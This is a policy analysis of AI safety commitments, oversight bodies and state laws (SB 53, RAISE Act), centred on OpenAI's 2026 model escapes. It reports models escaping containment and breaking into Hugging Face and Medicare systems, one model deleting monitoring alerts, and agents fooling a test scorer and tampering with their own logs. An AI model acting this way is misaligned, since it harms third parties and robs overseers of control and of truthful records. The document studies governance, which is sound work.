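The broadest attack, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It says Anthropic used its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees even as it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation", and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, announced its support in *Anthropic is Not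 a Safe AI Company* (2026). The statement's signatories, who disagree about much else, include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, noted that Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development, had signed too.

The statement is correct that Anthropic weakened its pledges, but "quietly" is harder to defend, because the company announced the February revision, explained it at length and logged the smaller changes. Some signatories, including a co-founder of xAI, have competing interests. The complaint about self-serving lobbying fits poorly with Williams and Freund's view that Anthropic does too little to promote regulation. The statement's criticism of Anthropic's branding is stronger, because investors and recruits who knew Anthropic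 as the company that would stop if it had to were relying on a policy it could change at will. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described a newly public company losing allies who had helped to build it.

### OpenAI's framework and its two pauses

OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023. The April 2025 version covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It dropped persuasion, which the original tracked. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

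The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are tighter than those in Anthropic's old footnote, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

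Both companies keep these frameworks apart from the documents they wrote to comply with the law. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and in May 2026 OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's rules (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the Preparedness Framework may use different definitions of catastrophic risk and can go beyond what the law requires. A company might therefore argue that its most demanding promises are outside the document that a prosecutor can enforce. A dispute over one OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex, already concerns how far California can hold the company to its framework.

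In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the pause to the breach of Hugging Face and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) that the pause was two weeks long. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had also moved resources to safety work.

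This may have followed the framework as written, since a Critical model was supposed to trigger a halt. An outsider could not easily tell, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). By 11 September Astra was on the market, OpenAI itself having decided that the safeguards were good enough for release. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that demand was so heavy that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

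OpenAI paused a second time on 20 September, when a research model escaped a restricted training environment and the mechanism for stopping it failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally the document would be a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star".

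OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of 18 November set firmer rules. Under them, OpenAI trains frontier models without a live internet connection and uses its strongest models to continually probe the barriers for weaknesses. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

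OpenAI did restrain itself. It disclosed embarrassing failures, interrupted expensive work and wrote rules that address the faults the escapes had exposed. The pauses also show that a company can stop alone for a week or two and remain a leader, which Anthropic's argument in February might lead a reader to doubt. But Karnofsky meant a pause of years, and an eleven-day pause to repair a test environment is little evidence of whether a company would accept one that long.

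No outside body is known to have ordered either pause, set its length or approved the restart. In August OpenAI promised tighter control of its test environments and network access, and a month later a model escaped again. An independent judge might have demanded more before work resumed, though it might also have missed the same gap. The new rules are easier to check than the old ones, since an inspector could, for example, time the 35-second shutdown. But inspectors mostly get access with OpenAI's consent and on terms it negotiates, unless the EU's AI Office uses its powers to demand access.

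OpenAI's leaders seem to agree that restraint by one company has limits. Siddiqui reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had talked to staff about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with competitors. OpenAI has also said it will advocate international standards for "determining when and how development should slow or stop".

### Who inside a company can stop a model

If no outsider can require a pause, much depends on whether anyone inside can overrule the chief executive. Anthropic's main safeguard of this kind is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees in 2023, and trustees choose their successors. The Trust can elect a majority of the board, and its appointees include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, appointed in May 2025.

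The Trust used to have little direct power over models. Under the 2025 policy, it learned of decisions only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had made them. Since February 2026, the Trust and the board must both approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. In April, Anthropic also gave the Trust the right to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. These gains partly offset the loss of the pause commitment, but there is no public record of the Trust blocking a model or rejecting a report. The stock market listing will add to the pressure. In *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026), critics say the listing will test the company's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success.

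OpenAI's counterpart is the Safety and Security Committee. The board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company appoints the committee's members from among its own directors. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair in 2024. On paper, the committee has a stronger power than Anthropic's Trust. Under agreements OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, it can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. The following month, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever done so, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. The power applies to releases, but both 2026 escapes involved models that OpenAI was still testing or training.

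Even formal power may not be enough. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. The dispute was not about whether to release a particular model, but its outcome may discourage directors from trying to stop a release.

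Staff can also act as a check, since they see evidence that outsiders don't. Anthropic lets employees report breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to keep them from raising safety concerns in public. The February policy gave all staff with ordinary clearance the unredacted Risk Reports, partly so they could object if the public version left out too much. In July Anthropic limited the unredacted reports to a group of at least 200 employees, citing the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. Everyone else with clearance gets a version with minimal redactions.

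Some employees have concluded that they can do more from outside. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Huamani (2026) reported that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Resignations can change what executives are willing to discuss, though they cannot stop a model. Siddiqui linked OpenAI's new interest in a joint pause to resignations, warnings from former researchers and the disclosures about escaped models.

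## California's SB 53 and the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Each company writes its own framework, so what the state can enforce depends on the company's wording. The first public dispute over a framework's wording came five weeks after the law took effect and concerned OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

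### What the statute requires

The statute, in AGORA's copy, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any used for later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on large developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause names only large developers, so a smaller company that breaks these rules can't be fined under SB 53.

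A framework has to address catastrophic risk, which the statute defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

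Large developers must review their frameworks every year and may change them at any time. After a material change, a company has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It can therefore relax a rule and release a model under the relaxed rule before explaining the change. When it releases the model, the company must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of outsiders' involvement, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the unredacted version for five years.

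SB 53 also forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception does not apply to the duty to follow the framework, so a company that sincerely misreads its own framework can still break the law. Penalties depend on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million per violation.

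The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and listed the concessions made to reduce opposition. These raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, added the good-faith exception and took companies' assessments of internal use out of public view. They also removed the independent audits, which would have begun only in 2030, too late to settle a dispute in 2026.

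### Protection for employees who report

Employees may know things that a company's published documents leave out. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

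Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these concerns. They must send a monthly update to the person who raised a concern and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in them.

These rules don't protect a risk analyst who goes to a journalist. They also don't cover contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill. Engineers outside the risk teams must rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects employees who report legal violations. SB 53 helps them indirectly, because a developer that departs from its framework now breaks the law.

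### The complaint

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the accompanying safety report, treated the model as "High" for cybersecurity, a first for the company. The model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on three sets of tests, which covered hacking puzzles, flaws in real web applications and attacks on simulated networks. It completed 12 of the 15 network scenarios at least once in 16 attempts, while its predecessor completed 8. OpenAI said it applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model was capable enough to count as High.

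If a model is rated High for cybersecurity, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to secure the model's weights and guard against misuse by customers. The framework also provides for safeguards against misalignment, the possibility that the model itself will act against its developer's wishes, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had criticised the Seoul signatories, alleged that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place and had therefore violated SB 53.

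OpenAI disputed this, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company said the misalignment safeguards applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in "proxy evaluations", and OpenAI's internal experts agreed that the model lacked it. In the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions.

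### Testing the two readings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its rules in a table with columns for risks and safeguards. In the row for High cybersecurity, the safeguards column calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. That condition appears in the risk column, which describes how a model could get past barriers such as monitoring and sandboxes (sealed environments for running a model) and, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", undermine OpenAI's ability to control every other risk.

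The system card applies that phrase to the safeguards and says OpenAI meant that they are "needed when High cyber capability occurs 'in conjunction with' long-range autonomy".

This reading has some logic, because if a risk arises only when a model can act alone for long periods, a company might reasonably apply the safeguard against it only then. The ambiguity also predates the complaint. In April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis, noted that the safeguards might depend on long-range autonomy and that "it's not clear". It called OpenAI "very untrustworthy on AI safety" and shows no sign of wanting to help the company.

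But the rest of the framework fits the Midas Project's reading better. Another table already lists, as a "potential response", a report on misalignment safeguards for any model with long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category. If the cybersecurity rule also depended on autonomy, it would mostly repeat that provision. Appendix C.2, to which the rule refers, treats lack of autonomy as one of several claims that OpenAI can use to show that the risk is low enough, and names tests of long-range autonomy as the evidence. Under that structure, a model's lack of autonomy is a way to meet the requirement, and OpenAI would still have to make the case in a report and submit it to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders.

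OpenAI could not easily have met the requirement through monitoring instead, because its system for monitoring staff use reviewed the model's actions after they had happened. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that this did not prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal use.

Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, its defence works only if the model lacked long-range autonomy. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack might require, without human direction. OpenAI conceded that it had no robust tests or threshold for this ability. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which gives a model tasks to complete on a computer's command line.

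The best evidence for OpenAI comes from Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-5.3-Codex before release. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, the model completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios and could not keep its reasoning coherent across stages. Other results in the system card count against OpenAI. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that the model was still making progress on hard problems after tens of hours. OpenAI wrote that its own network tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one test, the model set off alarms, found a key in a log file, used it to enter the monitoring system, and deleted the alerts. The Midas Project added that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

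Irregular's result makes it plausible that the model could not have run a serious attack alone. But while OpenAI assumed that the model had High cybersecurity ability because it could not rule that out, it proceeded as though the model lacked long-range autonomy, which it could not measure reliably.

On balance, the critics have the better reading of the framework, and OpenAI's evidence on autonomy is too weak to make up for it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. His claim goes too far, given the 2025 analysis. The ambiguity would help OpenAI argue that it made its public statements in good faith, and it might reduce a penalty. It would help less against a charge that the company had failed to comply with its framework.

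A prosecutor would still have to prove that the rule applied. It covers "large-scale internal deployment", which the framework does not define, and the system card shows that OpenAI staff were using the model but not how many. The timing of OpenAI's note about the rule's intended meaning is also a problem. If the note only explained the rule, OpenAI had to be right about what the rule already meant. If it changed the rule, SB 53 gave the company 30 days to publish a modified framework, and the change could not excuse earlier internal use.

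OpenAI could also argue that SB 53 doesn't enforce the Preparedness Framework because the framework concerns harm far above the statute's thresholds: harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But an incident that kills thousands also meets SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths, so the framework addresses harms that the statute covers. In its statement to Nolan, OpenAI defended its conduct under the Preparedness Framework and said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

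### What the attorney general has done

Only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53's penalty clause, so the Midas Project could publicise its allegation but not take it to court. In February, Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The office had been preparing for technical cases. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that Bonta had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

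Bonta's office acted more visibly after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. It announced a formal investigation of the breach in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The office also said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

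In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced the suit as a response to cybersecurity incidents. The suit alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the state accuses the company of deceptive safety claims and calls it a public nuisance, an old legal term for conduct that endangers the community. A court can decide a nuisance claim without interpreting a safety framework, and SB 53's $1 million cap does not limit what it may order. The suit could therefore affect OpenAI more than the February complaint without settling what the High rating required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

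Outsiders cannot settle that question from public documents, which don't include the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, the full results of the proxy tests, or any record of when OpenAI first noticed the ambiguity. California's public records law exempts any summary OpenAI may have sent the state of the risks from internal use, as well as reports from protected employees. From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual account of the employee reports the office has reviewed, but only in anonymous and aggregated form. The public might therefore never learn that a developer's staff had reported the same breach an outside group alleged.

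### Does the law reward vague promises?

OpenAI faced this complaint because its framework set a specific consequence for a specific rating. For a High rating in AI self-improvement, the framework requires only security controls, not misalignment safeguards. OpenAI could have put a model with that rating into wide internal use without misalignment safeguards, and nobody could have accused it of breaking its promise. A developer whose framework promised to "consider appropriate measures" for dangerous models would also have avoided that accusation.

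The law may also discourage cautious ratings. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High while doubting that it was, and that rating exposed the company to the complaint. A competitor with the same test results might decide that the evidence fell just short of its threshold. If it explained that judgement honestly and reasonably, the good-faith exception would protect its statements. SB 53 gives a company's lawyers reasons to prefer loose wording and high thresholds, although customers may still value a reputation for caution.

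The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that safety commitments tend to give way when they conflict with releasing a model. A dispute in July 2026 gave the group another example. After the Hugging Face breach, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to meet OpenAI's definition of "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level at which the company's framework requires it to halt development. The head of The Midas Project agreed. Part of the definition depends on whether a model can devise and carry out "novel strategies" against "hardened targets", phrases that leave a company plenty of room to argue that its model doesn't qualify.

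Defenders of SB 53 can reply that the law makes vagueness harder to hide. A large developer may no longer omit a subject the statute lists, hide a material change to its framework for more than 30 days, or mislead the public about whether it is following the framework. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework with its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex because both were public. Before 2026, no frontier AI law in California would have stopped a company from dropping an inconvenient safeguard without telling anyone.

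That is a real but modest gain, because a framework can be honest and still be weak. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law at minimum requires a company to adopt a voluntary plan of its choice, which it can change as needed, and not to violate the plan or lie about it. He considered a violation "especially embarrassing" because this minimum is so low.

Courts could reduce what a company gains from writing an ambiguous framework. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and SB 53 requires them to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. It is uncertain whether they would apply either principle to a company's framework, especially in a penalty case, where they may hesitate to punish a company for breaking a rule it could reasonably have misunderstood.

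A statute that set some of the standards itself would solve more of the problem, because a company could not avoid those standards by promising less. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made this request in August, although it had opposed the law. A stronger law would also suit OpenAI commercially, because it had already begun paying for stricter security, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune (2026) that competitors might find such costs harder to absorb. OpenAI's commercial interest is a reason to examine the details of its proposals, but it doesn't make common standards a bad idea.

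### New York adds a regulator

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, imposes much the same duties as SB 53 but creates an office to oversee compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

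| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework and report on each new model | Required of large developers | Same requirements |
| Definition of catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same definition |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as the governor announced |
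| Enforcement | Attorney General only | A new state office for some duties, the Attorney General for others |
| Power to add detailed rules | No agency can set standards for frameworks | The new office has broad rulemaking power |

The similarity is deliberate. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' requirements for frameworks and model reports as identical, so a developer can probably use one set of documents for both. New York gave up much larger fines to match California's law. The original text allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for any later one, according to Mondaq. The limit is still higher for repeat violations, but it is now $3 million, which is little to a company with revenue in the billions.

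The new office, part of the New York Department of Financial Services, matters more than the fines. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can write rules, and Davis Polk notes that it will share enforcement against large developers with the state's Attorney General. Depending on how far its power extends, the office might require a framework to state exactly which test results trigger each safeguard, or require a company to resolve an ambiguity before using a model widely. In California, nobody was responsible for asking OpenAI what its cybersecurity rule meant until GPT-5.3-Codex was already in use.

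The department already has some relevant experience because it enforces New York's cybersecurity rules for financial companies. It has long covered its costs by charging the banks and insurers it supervises, and charging AI developers the same way would give the new office income independent of the yearly state budget. Hiring may be harder than securing funds. The office will need people who can tell whether a command-line test is a fair substitute for a test of long-range autonomy, and it will have to compete for them with the companies it supervises.

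## The Hugging Face breach and the duty to report incidents

SB 53 also requires frontier developers to report their models' most serious failures to California. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first prominent test of that duty, and the state concluded that it did not apply.

### What happened, and when OpenAI knew

In early July, OpenAI was measuring how well two models could find and exploit software flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Both ran as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. The test environment was supposed to keep them off the internet, but according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents reached it on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. They gained administrator-level access to one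 group of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and some 700 of them joined the attack. The California State Assembly's background paper for legislators, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), cites Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions in five days. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agents had reached its own customers' data or gained broad access to Hugging Face customers' data.

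Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July, an internal alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. It told Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July. OpenAI took a week to discover its agents' probable role, but disclosed it quickly once it knew.

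The account in the state's later lawsuit is less favourable. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The difference matters because SB 53's reporting deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident.

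OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to act. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about agents probing the research network, and the staff on call said the test could continue. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over a piece of software in the test environment. The staff took the software offline, fixed the flaws they knew of, and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July, the day before agents got out again. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

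### The reporting rule, clause by clause

SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" in four ways. The wording in AGORA's copy of the statute applies to the breach as follows.

| Type of incident | Harm required | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury | No injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of event, but the damage was far too small |
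| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the conduct must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

The deception clause offers the best argument that OpenAI had to report. METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that OpenAI asked to examine the incident, told Forlini that the agents had put much of their effort into fooling the program that scored their test, and had tampered with the logs of their own actions to do it. The clause exempts deception during an evaluation only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking skill, so the exemption probably would not apply.

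OpenAI could reply that fooling a scoring program is cheating on a test, not subverting a company's safety controls. It could add that the agents got past the network barriers by exploiting software flaws, without deceiving anyone. The state would then have to show that the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the statute does not explain how to measure that. The case for a duty to report is reasonable but far from certain to succeed.

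If the breach had qualified, OpenAI could easily have met the 15-day limit. Counting from 20 July, a report would have been due by 4 August, two weeks after the company publicly disclosed the breach. But the statute does not define "discovering". If the deception clause had covered what staff found on 5 July, the report would have been due by 20 July, before OpenAI had told anyone but Hugging Face.

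A developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident could soon kill or badly hurt someone. However, this applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four definitions require that harm has already happened. If an escaped model were interfering with a hospital's systems but had not yet injured a patient, SB 53 might not require a report at all unless the model had also deceived its developer. That fits poorly with the legislature's stated aim of informing authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

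### The August hearing

Two committees of the California Assembly held a joint hearing on 10 August. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told them that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all entered the systems of real businesses with no human directing them. The state had learned of these incidents through "voluntary public disclosure, not a reporting obligation", according to the CalMatters transcript.

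Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Snow whether the state's online portal had received any reports under SB 53. Snow did not give a number, but said his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic to share information, and that OpenAI's breach "did not meet the threshold". He did not say which clause his office had considered. Bauer-Kahan then described the threshold as injury or death to 50 people or a billion dollars in damage, which is the test for a catastrophic risk. The test for loss of control requires only one death or bodily injury, though the breach would not have met that test either.

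Nobody at the hearing discussed the deception clause, and the committees' background paper had left it out of its summary of the law. Snow may not have known that the agents had falsified logs, because METR and Redwood published their findings on 26 August. But an office that relies on a company's public account to decide whether the company should have reported an incident will often have incomplete facts.

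OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, said that "loss of control" has both technical and legal meanings, and that he could not classify the incident until the company had finished its investigation.

A spokesperson for the emergency office said in a statement published by Mission Local in September that the law was never meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". There is a good case for some limit, because a small office that received a notice about every failed test could miss the important ones, and a developer's engineers would have to do paperwork during an emergency. The companies had also published far more about these breaches than SB 53's short form would have required. Bauer-Kahan herself told Snow that their voluntary accounts were probably more useful than anything the state would get under the law.

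That defence depends on companies continuing to disclose incidents voluntarily. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. SB 53 did not cover that incident either. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his broader 2024 bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in saying so, but SB 53 does have the gap he described.

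The number of reports may also be smaller than the office's statement suggests. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing, according to the complaint as reported in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The state's press release gave the figure as "at least 80". Even if all of those cases had been reportable, an office with a few qualified analysts could probably have read every report.

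Early reports can also help other developers. Kyla Guru, Anthropic's witness, testified that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted her company to search about 140,000 logs of its own tests. It found three cases in which its models had broken into real organisations. She said one of the models was not a frontier model, and suggested that legislators might need to lower the amount of computing power at which SB 53 applies. The law currently encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving less powerful models.

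Bauer-Kahan raised a more basic doubt, saying it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The law makes this hard for the public to judge. Incident reports, like the summaries of risks from internal use, are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027 the emergency office must produce an anonymised, aggregated report each year on the incidents it has reviewed. If a developer files nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether it had no serious incidents, failed to notice one, or chose not to report one.

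### What other authorities could demand

Attorney General Rob Bonta did not need a report under SB 53 to question OpenAI. His office had also secured safety promises from the company the year before, when it needed his approval to restructure as a for-profit business. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, describes the resulting memorandum as a binding agreement that "required security commitments from the company", including an internal committee that "reviews each model's safety and security".

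The memorandum gives California leverage that most governments lack. If OpenAI neglected a promised review, the state could accuse it of breaking an agreement without having to show that anyone was injured or that the event met SB 53's definition. But the promise to have a committee review models is mainly about procedure. If the committee reviewed a model conscientiously but overlooked a flaw in the test environment, OpenAI would still have kept its word.

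Bonta sued on 16 November under California's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance. The complaint's caption cites neither SB 53 nor the memorandum. Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that the state filed the case in San Francisco's Superior Court. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". A court could order OpenAI to change how it tests models and pay penalties, but OpenAI can still contest the allegations.

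Fifteen attorneys general from other states had written to OpenAI in early August, all of them Republicans according to Whitford's *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack* (2026). According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they demanded that OpenAI keep all relevant records, protect employees who report harmful conduct, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe. The announcement also shows that some of these offices still had a lot to learn about the technology. It says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model, but the prototype that drove the attack was for internal use only and had escaped during a test.

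Alabama, one of the fifteen, went further and issued a subpoena on 24 August. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) says the subpoena seeks all potentially relevant documents, data and information to establish whether OpenAI violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws. Those laws are an awkward fit because the direct victim was another company and the agents were not a product anyone had bought. Alabama would probably need to find a misleading statement to consumers or show that OpenAI's poor containment made its products unsafe for them.

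Members of Congress also asked OpenAI for key records, "to little avail", as Mission Local put it.

| Authority | What it could compel | What it is known to have obtained |
|---|---|---|
| California's emergency office | An incident report, if the event met SB 53's definition, and summaries of risks from internal use | Voluntary cooperation from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| California's Attorney General | Documents and answers by subpoena, and changes in conduct if a court agrees | OpenAI's statement that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times |
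| Fifteen attorneys general acting jointly | Nothing by letter, though it puts OpenAI on notice to keep evidence | Nothing made public |
| Alabama's Attorney General | Documents and data by subpoena | Nothing made public |
| Members of Congress | Nothing by letter, though a committee can issue a subpoena | Very little |

The most revealing figure from these inquiries went to Bonta's office, which has general powers to investigate businesses. The office that SB 53 put in charge of incident reports had no right to demand it. Bonta's office also had the 2025 memorandum and a staff of lawyers, and the company was in its own state and could expect to need its goodwill again. A prosecutor without those advantages might have learned much less.

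### Three months before Australia knew

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By contrast, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face within a day of suspecting its own agents.

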